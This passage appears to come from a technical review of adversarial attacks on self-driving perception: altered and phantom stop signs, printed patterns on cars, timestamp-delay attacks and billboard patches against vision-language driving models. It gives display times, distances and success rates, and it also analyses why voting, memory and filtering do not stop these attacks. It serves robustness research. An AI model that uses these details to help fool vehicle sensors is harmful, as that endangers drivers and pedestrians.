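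Testers usually measure success over fixed ranges of distance, such as 5 m, rather than over memorization segments. Wang and colleagues therefore apply each range's frame-level rate to the segments inside it. For n ranges with rates f₁ to fₙ, this gives their two metrics:

- SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d / (n × v × t)), for hiding
- SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(d / (n × v × t)), for appearing

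The exponent is the number of memorization segments per range.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In white-box tests, SIB's hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing version, but the hiding version's SysHA was 45.1%, while the appearing version's SysAA was 87.6%. When Wang and colleagues transferred both to six other detectors, SysHA averaged 12.4% and SysAA averaged 64.2%.

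Memory also leaves little room to improve an appearing attack. One refinement raised the frame-level rate of RP2's appearing version by 22 percentage points but raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

### One altered sign at 30 mph

How often the white-box attacks hid a stop sign depended heavily on the car's distance from it. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign as the car approached, with the system-level result in the last row.

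| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

For RP2, the product of the six rates is 0.0065. At 30 mph the car covers 13.4 m in a second. If memorizing takes 1 second, the exponent is 30 / (6 × 13.4) = 0.37, and the attack's chance of success is 0.0065^0.37, or about 15%. If memorizing takes 0.1 seconds, the exponent is ten times as large and the attack has almost no chance of success.

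The published 6.6% is an average over three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and 20 values of t between 0.05 and 1 second. Putting the rounded rates directly into the formula gives an average of about 5% over the same speeds and values of t. The difference may arise because Wang and colleagues average the rates instead of multiplying them for segments longer than one range.

Speed matters as much as t, because a slower car has more chances to memorize the sign. At 5 mph, the speed of the road test, the chance of hiding the RP2 sign from a system that needs a full second to memorize it falls from 15% to about 1 in 80,000. A 5 mph test therefore favours a car with memory far more than normal driving does.

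Under SysHA, a detection 3 m from the sign also counts as a success for the car. That is reasonable for a display, but a car that brakes by itself at 30 mph has to detect the sign before the decision point, which is about 15 m from the sign even with hard braking. The last column below shows the result of the same formula for only the ranges beyond 15 m.

| Time to memorize the sign | Distance driven in that time | RP2 hides the sign until the car passes it | RP2 hides the sign until the decision point |
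|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13.4 m | 15% | 85% |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 2.3% | 73% |
| 0.25 s | 3.4 m | 0.05% | 53% |
| 0.1 s | 1.3 m | less than 0.000001% | 20% |

SIB hides the sign in at least 99% of frames beyond 15 m, so at any of these values of t it succeeds until the decision point on at least 97% of approaches. Memory can't store a sign that the detector hasn't found yet, so it protects much less against hiding attacks when the car has to stop at a sign than when it only has to display one.

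Part of RP2's success at long range may not be due to the attack. The target was YOLO v2, which in Wang and colleagues' earlier phone footage never detected even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m. Without the two farthest ranges, RP2's average falls from 56.8% to 35%. The SysHA calculation hardly changes, because the rates at those ranges are close to 100% and multiplying by them has little effect.

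### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the segment rates assumes that the segments are independent, but successive parts of one approach seldom are. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and an attack works for the whole approach in bright sun but never under cloud. Each segment then has a success rate of 50%. Multiplying the rates would give 3.1% for hiding attacks and 96.9% for appearing attacks, but both succeed on 50% of approaches. Shared causes such as weather make hiding easier and appearing harder than the formulas predict.

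Within a segment, the formulas assume the opposite, that all the frames have the same result. Between 5 and 10 m, the detector found the RP2 sign in 90% of frames, and SysHA treats this as a 90% chance of memorizing the sign in each segment. If the frames were independent, a system that needs 30 consecutive detections would have a 4% chance of memorizing the sign, while one that uses a majority vote would almost certainly memorize it.

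An average can also obscure large differences between detectors. Wang and colleagues transferred RP2 to six detectors, where its SysHA averaged 14.5%, compared with 6.6% on the model it was designed for. SysHA was higher on the six even though RP2 hid the sign in fewer frames (42.6% against 56.8%), probably because one or two of them failed to find the sign over nearly the whole approach.

The largest uncertainty is in t. Wang and colleagues tried no display shorter than one second, so their memory test showed only that one second is enough for C2, C3 and C4. They also used an unaltered sign and a parked car. The true value could be a tenth of the upper limit, and for RP2 that is the difference between a 15% chance and practically none. Trying displays of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds in the same test would narrow the range considerably.

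### Half a second on a billboard

Older experiments on driver-assistance systems did use such short displays, to try to make the car react to something that wasn't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested what they call phantoms, which are projected or on-screen images of signs, people or cars. They tried these on a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver.

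Researchers projected a stop sign onto a screen 2 m in front of the Tesla for between 1/24 of a second (one projector frame) and one second, to find the shortest effective display. According to Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the Tesla reliably, and 0.125 seconds was enough for the Mobileye. *MobilBye* (2019) had found a similar limit for the Mobileye 630 PRO. A projected speed limit sign worked at 0.1 seconds but not at shorter times, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

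A short display also worked on a moving car. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) put a stop sign into half a second of a fast-food advertisement and played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road. The Tesla's Autopilot detected the sign and stopped the car. The depth sensors detected no object matching the sign, but the system acted on the camera's detection anyway. Nassi and colleagues think this is probably a deliberate "better safe than sorry" policy.

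These experiments measured whether the systems reacted to a sign, not how long they kept it. The hardware is also several generations old, but the results give an idea of how long a car might need to see a sign before accepting it. If C2 needed 0.42 seconds to memorize a sign, RP2 would have about a 1% chance of hiding one for the whole approach at 30 mph.

Taking longer to accept a sign makes a system harder to fool with phantoms but easier to fool with hiding attacks. If the system stores a sign after 0.1 seconds, a hiding attack has almost no chance of succeeding over the whole approach, but a phantom lasting three frames is enough to deceive it. If the system waits a full second, it ignores half-second phantoms, but RP2 has a 15% chance of succeeding. The designer sets this time through the vote that a sign must pass before it enters the memory.

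Memory makes that vote more important even without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a Tesla interpreting a Burger King sign as a stop sign. If a system stored a sign after a single detection, it would store the red advertisement from the earlier example on 97% of approaches, assuming 67 independent frames per approach. A 3-of-5 vote would reduce that to at most 5%.

### Fake signs on newer cars

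A more recent test used printed patterns that stay in view for the whole approach. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, generated images that detectors recognize as signs but most people do not. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the printed patterns ten times per scenario, with the pattern straight ahead or off to one side. The patterns were meant to make one car display a 5 km/h limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign.

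The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, the testers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over into the next. The result is consistent with appearing attacks being easier than hiding attacks, but it doesn't measure the difference, because the attacks and possibly the cars differed from those in the hiding test.

At night, a fake stop sign fooled the detector in 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would raise this to 100% for the whole system, but they didn't test the stop sign on a car. The SysAA formula gives 96% for five independent segments at 47.8%, and 73% for two. The night-time rate was also lower at long range, where early detection would most affect a car that brakes by itself.

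In their simulations, the car stopped for their own pattern in all ten runs, but never for three patterns from earlier attacks. One of these, an appearing version of SIB, worked only within about 15 m, which left too little time to affect the car's decision. Success in one segment is enough to display a false sign, but the car stops for it only if that success comes early enough.

### When to delete a sign

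The system can delete a stop sign once the car has passed it, so a false one causes at most one needless stop. A speed limit takes effect when the car passes the sign, so the system has to keep the limit until it finds another sign or the car leaves the road. If the next sign is a kilometre away, a false limit lasts about 75 seconds at 30 mph. A 5 km/h limit on a motorway, an example from Ma and colleagues, could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision. Checking the value would help, since *MobilBye* found that the Mobileye unit accepted speed limits that don't exist on real roads.

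**Later frames without the sign.** A system could delete a stored sign when the camera has a clear view of its position but the detector no longer finds it. This would remove a phantom soon after the billboard changed, but it would also remove some real signs under attack. Under FTE, the detector finds the stop sign in 97% of frames between 15 and 20 m away but in only 11% over the last 5 m. Deleting the sign at that point could release the brakes just before the stop line.

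A vanished phantom and an altered sign can look the same in the detections, so the system needs other evidence. Lidar could check whether a board of about the right size stands at the stored position, though it can't read the board. If doubt remains, the system should decide based on the possible consequences. For a stop sign, the car can keep the record and brake gently, because running a real sign is usually worse than slowing for a false one. For an implausibly low speed limit on a fast road, it's safer to drop the record or leave the decision to the driver.

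The detector may read a sign as 30 from a distance and as 80 close up. Wang and colleagues point out that the result then depends on whether a later class replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, the system keeps the class from the farthest segment, where the sign is smallest and easiest to misread. If it does, then for a speed limit the system uses the class from the nearest segment, and an attack needs to work only there. Storing a weighted vote instead of a single class avoids both problems, because close frames count for more but can't erase the earlier ones.

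A road worker may hold a paddle with "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other. If the system keeps "stop" until the car has passed, the car will stay stopped even after the worker turns the paddle to "slow". Electronic speed limits can also change during an approach. For signs that can change, the latest clear reading should replace the stored one.

Some signs travel with a vehicle, such as the folding stop arm on an American school bus, and Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a pattern on the back of a lorry. Position can help to identify these moving signs and patterns. If the car follows a lorry at 30 mph, the pattern's calculated position moves forward by about 4.5 m in ten frames, while a roadside sign stays in the same place to within the measurement error. The system should therefore store a sign by its position only if that position is consistent across several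 detections. The car must still respond to a moving stop arm, but a tracker should handle it.

A stop sign at the end of a slip road doesn't apply to cars on the main road. The system has to assign the sign to a lane before acting on it, because otherwise a car on the main road would stop before passing the sign. The system must also check the assignment again when the car changes course. Suppose a sign is 20 m ahead and 3 m to the right, and the car bears left by 45 degrees at a fork. By the position formulas, the sign is now 12 m ahead and 16 m to the right. It is still in front of the car, so the passing rule would keep it, but it's much too far to the side to apply to the new road. A limit on the sideways distance would delete it.

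A false sign will usually be missing from the map, but so will a new or temporary one, and temporary signs often protect people working in the road. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, including every brand they tested, combine the camera with a map. When tested on a car-park roof, the cars also displayed signs that no map could have contained, so a missing map entry did not prevent recognition.

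A system that does use a map should require more evidence for a sign missing from the map, rather than reject it. Requiring only extra frames adds little protection. In the sequential test described earlier, if the missing entry made a sign 100 times less likely, the starting sum would fall by 4.6. Two more detections would make up for that in less than a tenth of a second, and a phantom that lasts half a second provides about fifteen.

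Requiring detections over a distance, such as 10 m of travel, would be more effective. At 30 mph this takes 0.75 seconds, longer than the phantom lasts. A printed pattern or a restaurant sign would still be accepted, because it stays in view. The requirement also delays accepting real signs that are missing from the map. A detector that finds signs from 45 m away would accept one at 35 m, early enough for the car to stop on a dry road. A detector that finds them only from 20 m would accept the sign at 10 m, too late for the car to stop before the line.

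## Neural networks that combine frames internally

Votes, trackers and sign memories all combine finished detections, so they have nothing to combine for an object that the detector misses in every frame. A detector can instead combine the frames internally, by keeping some of the features it computed from earlier frames. Features are the intermediate numbers that a network computes from an image before it produces its answer. *A Unified 3D Object Perception Framework for Real-Time Outside-In Multi-Camera Systems* (2026) calls this approach feature-level fusion and contrasts it with tracking, which links the detections afterwards.

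A simplified example shows how much this can help. Suppose a distant object raises the detector's score by 1 on average, random noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1, and the detector reports an object when the score exceeds 3. It finds the object in 2.3% of frames and mistakes an empty spot for an object in 0.13%. Over 16 independent frames, a system that accepts a single detection finds the object 31% of the time and accepts an empty spot as an object 2.1% of the time. If the network adds up the 16 scores instead, the object raises the total by 16 on average, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 4. With a threshold of 12, the system finds the object 84% of the time and still accepts an empty spot only 0.13% of the time.

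Voting can recover much of this advantage if the detector also passes on its weak detections. With a threshold of 0.5 per frame, a vote requiring detections in 11 of 16 frames finds the object 63% of the time, with 0.2% false acceptances. Both methods gain less if the frames share a cause of error, such as fog.

### Moving old features to the right place

The network can't simply add up features from successive frames, because the car and other objects have moved in between. For each new frame, it

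1. computes features from the new image
2. shifts the stored features to where their objects should be by now
3. merges the old and new features
4. detects objects from the result
5. stores features for the next frame.

For the shift, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PQR3D*, use

new position = E × old position + v × Δt

Here E converts positions from the car's old location and heading to its new ones, v is the object's estimated velocity and Δt is the time between the frames. *DQ3D* (2025) also corrects for both the car's motion and the object's. At 30 mph a car covers 6.7 m in half a second, so the features of a parked van 30 m ahead should be moved to 23.3 m. If the van is approaching at the same speed, they should be moved to 16.6 m. An error of 2 m/s in the estimated velocity misplaces them by 1 m after half a second and by 4 m after two seconds.

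Detectors differ in what they store. *ExQuery* (2026) distinguishes image features, features on a bird's-eye-view grid (a map of the surroundings seen from above), and object queries. An object query is a list of numbers that describes one possible object, including its position.

### A recurrent memory, a queue and attention

A recurrent memory holds one state and updates it with every frame. In its simplest form,

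new state = (1 − g) × shifted old state + g × new features

With g = 0.2, a frame's features enter the memory with a weight of 0.2 and still have a weight of about 0.02 ten frames later. In practice, the network learns such weights in training, and they can vary with the image content. Sparse4D v2, one of the detectors in Ye and colleagues' comparison, carries its object queries forward from frame to frame in this way. The amount of computation per frame stays the same however long the drive, but there is no fixed age at which old evidence is discarded.

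*CAM3DNet* (2026) keeps a queue of 1,024 query states, enough for four frames. After each frame, it adds the 256 queries with the highest confidence and removes the oldest 256. Before the next frame, it updates the stored positions but leaves the description of each object unchanged. Few scenes contain 256 objects. The nuScenes dataset, for example, averages about 35 labelled objects per labelled frame. A faint object can therefore stay in the queue without ever passing a detection threshold.

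Four frames cover two seconds at two frames a second, but only 0.13 seconds at 30 frames a second. At either rate, if the car waits behind a lorry that hides a stop sign, a queue that adds entries at regular time intervals soon drops the frames that showed the sign. A designer could instead add an entry for every metre travelled, so that the queue doesn't change while the car stands still. That queue would have no recent entries showing a pedestrian who steps off the kerb during the wait, so the car would need both kinds of queue.

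Attention lets the network choose how much weight each stored feature gets. In a bird's-eye-view detector, it works as follows:

1. The network projects the camera features onto the grid.
2. It shifts and rotates the stored grids to match the car's new position.
3. For each cell, it compares the current features with the old ones at and around the same place, and gives each a score.
4. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by dividing e^score by the sum of e^score over all the candidates.
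5. It takes the weighted sum as the cell's new features.

Suppose a lorry has just hidden a parked car. If the current features score 0, those from half a second ago score 2 and those from a second ago score 1, their weights are 9%, 67% and 24% respectively, so the cell still mostly describes the parked car. BEVFormer, a widely copied detector, applies attention to the previous grid, which contains information from older frames, so it is also recurrent. *DenseBEV* (2025) combines past grids with a queue of past detections.

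### Gains on nuScenes

The main nuScenes score runs from 0 to 100 and combines mean average precision with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. PQR3D has the best result in Ye and colleagues' comparison of camera-only detectors, scoring 71.6 on the test set with a mean average precision of 64.9%. However, this version also uses future frames, which a car on the road doesn't have. Among the detectors not marked as using future frames, RoPETR from 2025 scores 69.0. A version of RoPETR that takes larger images and adds processing at test time scores 70.9.

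These totals also depend on the size of the image network and on training. To isolate one use of earlier frames, Ye and colleagues trained the same detector three times:

| How queries pass between frames | nuScenes score | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| They do not | 55.5 | 45.3% |
| From each frame to the next along the video | 55.7 | 45.7% |
| Within a separate short window for each frame | 56.6 | 46.5% |

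All three versions already use image features from several frames, so the 1.1-point gain is only part of the benefit of using past frames.

Using several frames most clearly improves estimates of speed, which a single image hardly shows. DETR3D, which uses one frame, has an average velocity error of 0.84 m/s and a mean average precision of 34.9%. BEVFormer, which also uses earlier frames, has an error of 0.39 m/s and a precision of 41.6% with the same image network and image size. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so not all of the improvement comes from the earlier frames.

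*Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of frames given to a detector, using images half a second apart. Average precision for cars on nuScenes was 52.2% with two frames, 63.1% with three and 73.2% with four. The test covered only cars and used a much older network, so a designer shouldn't expect a current detector to gain ten points per added frame.

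According to *MVAT* (2025), combining frames helps most with hidden and distant objects. In one image from Ye and colleagues, PQR3D finds a distant vehicle that their baseline misses, but a single image can't show how often this happens. The ten object classes in nuScenes don't include traffic signs, so none of these scores measures how much the earlier frames help with a stop sign at 45 m.

### No H, R or vote count to inspect

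A network that merges features has no setting for how long an object stays in its output after disappearing from view, whereas a tracker has a limit on misses and a vote has a required number of detections. In the network, this time depends on the learned weights and the scene, so an engineer has to measure it, for example by covering a car in recorded video and counting the frames until the car is no longer in the output. The result may be different for a pedestrian or at night.

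The memory can also preserve errors. Ye and colleagues point out that an inaccurate query can pass forward and affect later frames. If a reflection on a wet road produces a confident query, the network starts the next frame with a candidate object already in that place. PQR3D limits the damage by rebuilding its queries from a short window of frames for every prediction and then discarding them. A frame that produces an error still affects every window that contains it, which means four predictions in a row when the window holds four frames half a second apart.

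Adding a vote after the network gives the engineer a count again, but the votes share most of their evidence. If each output were a plain average of four independent frames, neighbouring outputs would have three frames in common and a correlation of 0.75. The designer should therefore measure the correlation on the network's outputs, because one measured on a single-frame detector would be too low.

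### Features from the wrong moment

Merging also depends on knowing when each sensor recorded its data. Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 frames a second and lidar 10 to 20 scans, so the system pairs each camera frame with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest, if the difference is within a set tolerance. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, point out that this check covers only the timestamps. A scan with the wrong timestamp can therefore be paired with a camera frame from a different moment. If the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph, an error of 0.1 seconds misplaces a parked car by 1.3 m and a car approaching at the same speed by 2.7 m.

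One study tested two detectors that combine camera and lidar, and one tracker, on recorded driving data. Delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced average precision for cars by up to 88.5%, though typical drops were smaller. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced the tracker's accuracy by 73%. In a simulation with the Autoware driving software, such delays led to collisions and needless braking. The study also cites earlier work in which small accidental delays degraded detection.

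A camera-only network can fail in a similar way, because the shift formula contains Δt. If the system uses timestamps to look up how far the car has moved, an error of 0.1 seconds at 30 mph misplaces all the stored features by 1.3 m.

In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) measured how delays affect driving in the CARLA simulator. They tested three policies trained by reinforcement learning (PPO, SAC and DARRL) and one based on a vision-language model, which connects an image network to a language model. During a drive of at most 50 steps, an attacker could replace the current input up to 30 times with input from ten steps earlier. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision.

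| Driving policy | No delays | Random delays, one input | Random delays, all inputs | Delays at chosen moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 18.6% |
| Vision-language | 2% | 0% | 2% | 62% |

The chosen delays were fewer than the random ones but caused far more collisions. They still affected about half the steps of a full-length drive, which is a severe disturbance. Testing with only random delays would have made the vision-language policy seem almost immune to delays.

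### Attacks on a detector with four frames

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether using earlier frames is enough alone to protect a detector from attack. They ran white-box attacks on their four-frame network by digitally adding a patch to recorded images. The patch covered about 1% of the image and had the same pattern in every scene. It reduced average precision for cars from 73.2% to 6.2% on nuScenes and from 74.8% to 13.6% on KITTI.

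They also added faint noise across the whole image in only some of the four frames. With noise in all four, average precision on KITTI fell to 2.1%. With noise in the oldest frame alone, it was still 58.5%, even when they had designed the noise for that frame. Altering the frames just before the current one had the most effect, much more than altering only the current frame. This kind of network can therefore miss a car in a clear frame because something spoiled the frames before it, which can't happen to a single-frame detector.

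Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that a longer history makes the network more robust, but four frames were not enough. Training the network on attacked images helped much more. On nuScenes, it raised average precision under a new patch to 61.9%, with no loss on unaltered images. But a network trained against noise still fell to 3.5% average precision under a patch, and noise designed for one sequence could still suppress every detection. The researchers didn't compare the network with a vote over single-frame detections, so the results don't show which is harder to attack.

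### Patches beside the road and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the scene and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h and passed a patch on a bus shelter. In the other, the car passed a patch on a billboard at 85 km/h, with a concrete barrier on its right. The attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning towards the barrier.

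With a patch, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. To measure persistence, Fernandez and colleagues averaged the longest unbroken run of frames in which the attack succeeded in each trial. The averages ranged from 6.2 to 7.8 frames. They conclude that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would fail to stop the attack.

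They inferred this from the run lengths without running a filter. The inference is plausible because they sampled only one frame every half second, so the runs lasted about three to four seconds. If the frames in between also failed, a run would span about 100 frames at the camera's full rate, and a five-frame vote at that rate could not correct it. But by their figures, only 80% of the Dolphins trials contained five failures in a row, so a five-frame consensus would have blocked the unsafe recommendation in the other 20%.

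The run lengths are also hard to reconcile with the highway scenario. The billboard comes into view at about 80 m, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for about seven samples, yet LeapVAD's average longest run in this scenario is 7.8.

A filter that triggers braking when the output for any of the last five samples mentions a pedestrian might do better than a consensus. Under attack, the models' output still mentioned the pedestrian in 21% to 48% of frames, compared with about 90% to 95% without the attack. If frames were independent, the filter would trigger braking in 70% to 96% of five-sample windows. The real figure is probably lower, since successive frames tend to fail together, but only a test with the filter running could measure it.

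The long runs don't seem to depend on the models having a memory. OmniDrive processes each frame separately, yet its runs averaged 6.2 to 6.9 frames, presumably because the patch stayed in view. LeapVAD, which retrieves examples from a stored bank, had the longest runs, and Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to the memory. But on the highway it averaged 7.8 frames against 6.9 for OmniDrive, and that 0.9-frame difference is smaller than the spread of about 1.4 frames they report for each average.

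An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses could still succeed. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2025) used the same simulated scenarios and sampling rate, but tested each patch on the two models it wasn't designed for. At the crossing, the transferred patches succeeded in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. A separate table gives 58.3% to 72.1% for what the paper defines as the same quantity. Both ranges are approximate because each combination had five trials of 8 to 12 frames.

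They argue that such persistent errors can overwhelm temporal filtering, but again did not run a filter. They report the share of frames that failed but not how many failed in a row, which matters more for filtering.

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, targeted the relation between frames. They digitally altered recorded driving videos, first changing objects in selected frames and then adding changes in moving regions to make successive frames less similar. They designed the changes on other models and tested them on Video-LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Dolphins. On 800 videos from the BDD100K dataset, adding the changes in moving regions raised the attack's success rate from 32.6% to 71% for Video-LLaVA and from 45% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. The rate stayed at about 46% for Dolphins, the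 only one made for driving.

A larger change of any kind might have caused the same increase, even without disrupting the relation between frames. The added changes made the images visibly less like the originals, lowering the similarity score from 0.93 to 0.82. The definition of success is also loose, because an attack counted as successful if the model's descriptions before and after it had a word overlap below 0.5. By that measure, "slow down" and "reduce speed" have no overlap, although they mean the same thing. Bin Jahlan and colleagues didn't measure driving actions or how many frames an error lasted, so it is unclear from their success rates whether a temporal filter would have helped.

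## Altered signs seen from changing distances

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues proposed voting over frames because they expected an altered sign to fool the detector over only a small part of the car's approach. Other researchers soon produced patterns that worked over a range of distances. Researchers have since disputed how wide that range is and whether it covers the stretch of road where the car must decide to stop.

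### Prints at 0.5 and 1.5 metres

Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs and altered the photographs with three standard methods: the fast sign method, which makes one large change; an iterative version of it; and L-BFGS, which searches for a smaller change. They altered 100 signs to fool the YOLO detector and another 30 to fool a separate network that only classifies signs. Then they printed everything on A4 paper, photographed the prints from two distances and ran YOLO on the new photographs.

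The table gives the share of prints that YOLO detected, with that share as a percentage of the clean rate in brackets.

| Prints | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 signs, unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered against the detector, fast sign | 57% (88%) | 29% (104%) |
| Altered against the detector, iterative | 29% (45%) | 27% (96%) |
| Altered against the detector, L-BFGS | 34% (52%) | 33% (118%) |
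| 30 signs, unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| Altered against the classifier, fast sign | 47% (70%) | 7% (23%) |
| Altered against the classifier, iterative | 40% (60%) | 20% (67%) |
| Altered against the classifier, L-BFGS | 67% (100%) | 34% (113%) |

The iterative attack on the detector cut detection to 45% of the clean rate at 0.5 m but had almost no effect at 1.5 m. The fast sign attack on the classifier worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to the patterns' texture. The patterns made against the detector were fine-grained and blurred away with distance, while those made against the classifier were coarser and remained visible. If so, each pattern has a distance at which it works best.

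The experiment compared views of A4 prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. A 30-inch stop sign is about 3.6 times as wide as a sheet of A4, so the prints looked as large as a real sign would from 1.8 m and 5.4 m. Both of these distances are well inside the 15 m braking distance at 30 mph, too close for a car to stop in time. The experiment did not test the longer distances at which a car would need to detect the sign in order to stop.

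The clean rate of 28% at 1.5 m is a second weakness, because an attack can't hide a sign that the detector already misses. The paper's other measure, the destruction rate, avoids this problem by counting only signs that YOLO detected in their clean form. For the iterative attack, the published percentages match 44 signs hidden out of 65 at 0.5 m and 4 out of 28 at 1.5 m. Four out of 28 is compatible with a true rate between 4% and 33%, but the fall from 68% is still too large to be chance, so this pattern lost most of its effect when the distance tripled.

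For the road test, the researchers fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered prints, but the camera recorded only two frames a second. The paper gives no speed, but at 30 mph the car would travel 6.7 m between frames and record four or five frames between 45 m and 15 m from the sign. YOLO also detected the posters, clean or altered, only from closer than the metal sign, so the test provides little evidence about long range. The researchers did not run the majority vote they proposed.

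The tests showed that three methods designed for a single digital image failed when the view changed, but they couldn't show that every pattern would fail. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and asked whether anyone could build examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions".

### Patterns designed for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) responded the same month with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which cited the failures that Lu and colleagues had reported. Their method optimizes one pattern to work well on average over many random views, with different sizes, rotations, positions and lighting, rather than in a single image.

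"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested 1,000 altered images, each in 1,000 new random views. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class in 96.4% of views and the correct class in 0.9%. The paper also describes a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface, photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in two. If frames of a sign gave results like these, voting across frames could not recover the correct class.

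A pattern generally has to be more visible to work across more kinds of view. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a 2022 survey, adds that patterns meant to fool detectors must be large enough for the camera to capture, and that they stand out on traffic signs because signs have plain designs.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The car tests described earlier also used their attack, RP2. They designed it using photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, as well as simulated changes. Black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames from a moving car. A majority vote over the drive would have returned the speed limit. A sliding window could have returned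 the stop sign only where the remaining 15% of frames came close together.

That test targeted LISA-CNN, a small network the researchers had built, which classified 91% of ordinary test images correctly. Stickers worked against their second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, in 87.5% of the video frames. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) criticize later research for largely repeating experiments on these two models.

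Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, ran a drive-by test with printed signs on a pole. The car started about 80 feet (24 m) away and drove at about 10 mph, and the software processed one in five frames of 30-frame-per-second video. The software read their altered traffic sign as the attacker's chosen sign in 95.74% of the frames in which it detected the sign. The rate was 95.24% for a made-up sign and 56.60% for an altered logo.

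At that speed, one pass gives about 33 processed frames, and at 30 mph it would give 11. The 95.74% figure is consistent with 45 of 47 frames, a small sample. *DARTS* (2018), a longer version of the study, reports an average of 92.82% over three runs for each of two signs.

Both figures leave out frames in which the software found no sign. If it found the sign in half the frames, a 95.74% success rate would be only 48% of all frames. A majority vote over all frames would then reject the false class, while a vote over only the frames with a detection would accept it. The detection stage here looked for circles and triangles by their edges, so the attack only had to fool the classifier after it.

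Sitawarin and colleagues found that ordinary logos also triggered the shape finder, but the classifier gave them low confidence and assigned them different classes as the view changed. They point out that a system can ignore such objects because their class is inconsistent from frame to frame. Their altered logos and signs mostly kept the same class in simulated views, with high confidence, so this check would not remove them.

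### Fooling a detector as well as a classifier

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the RP2 signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones, and Faster R-CNN found even small and distant signs. The paper reports no detection rates because Lu and colleagues thought the effect was too strong to need statistics.

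They gave several reasons why a classifier is easier to fool:

- The RP2 tests cut the sign out of each frame and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels. If the cut follows the edge of the sign, the sign always fills the picture, and most of the effect of distance and angle disappears.
- A detector has to find the sign by itself, and its boxes are rarely exact. The pattern therefore appears in a slightly different position each time.
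- With so few pixels, an attack needs to change less. YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 × 64 pixels.
- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign, which the attacker can't alter.

A test on cropped and resized signs contains many frames but hardly any change of distance. This matters most when judging a claim about a car's whole approach to a sign.

The rejoinder tested YOLO on RP2 signs, which had been designed against LISA-CNN and similar classifiers. The test showed that these patterns did not transfer to detectors. It did not show what a pattern designed against a detector could do, and the rejoinder claimed only that nobody had yet shown such a pattern.

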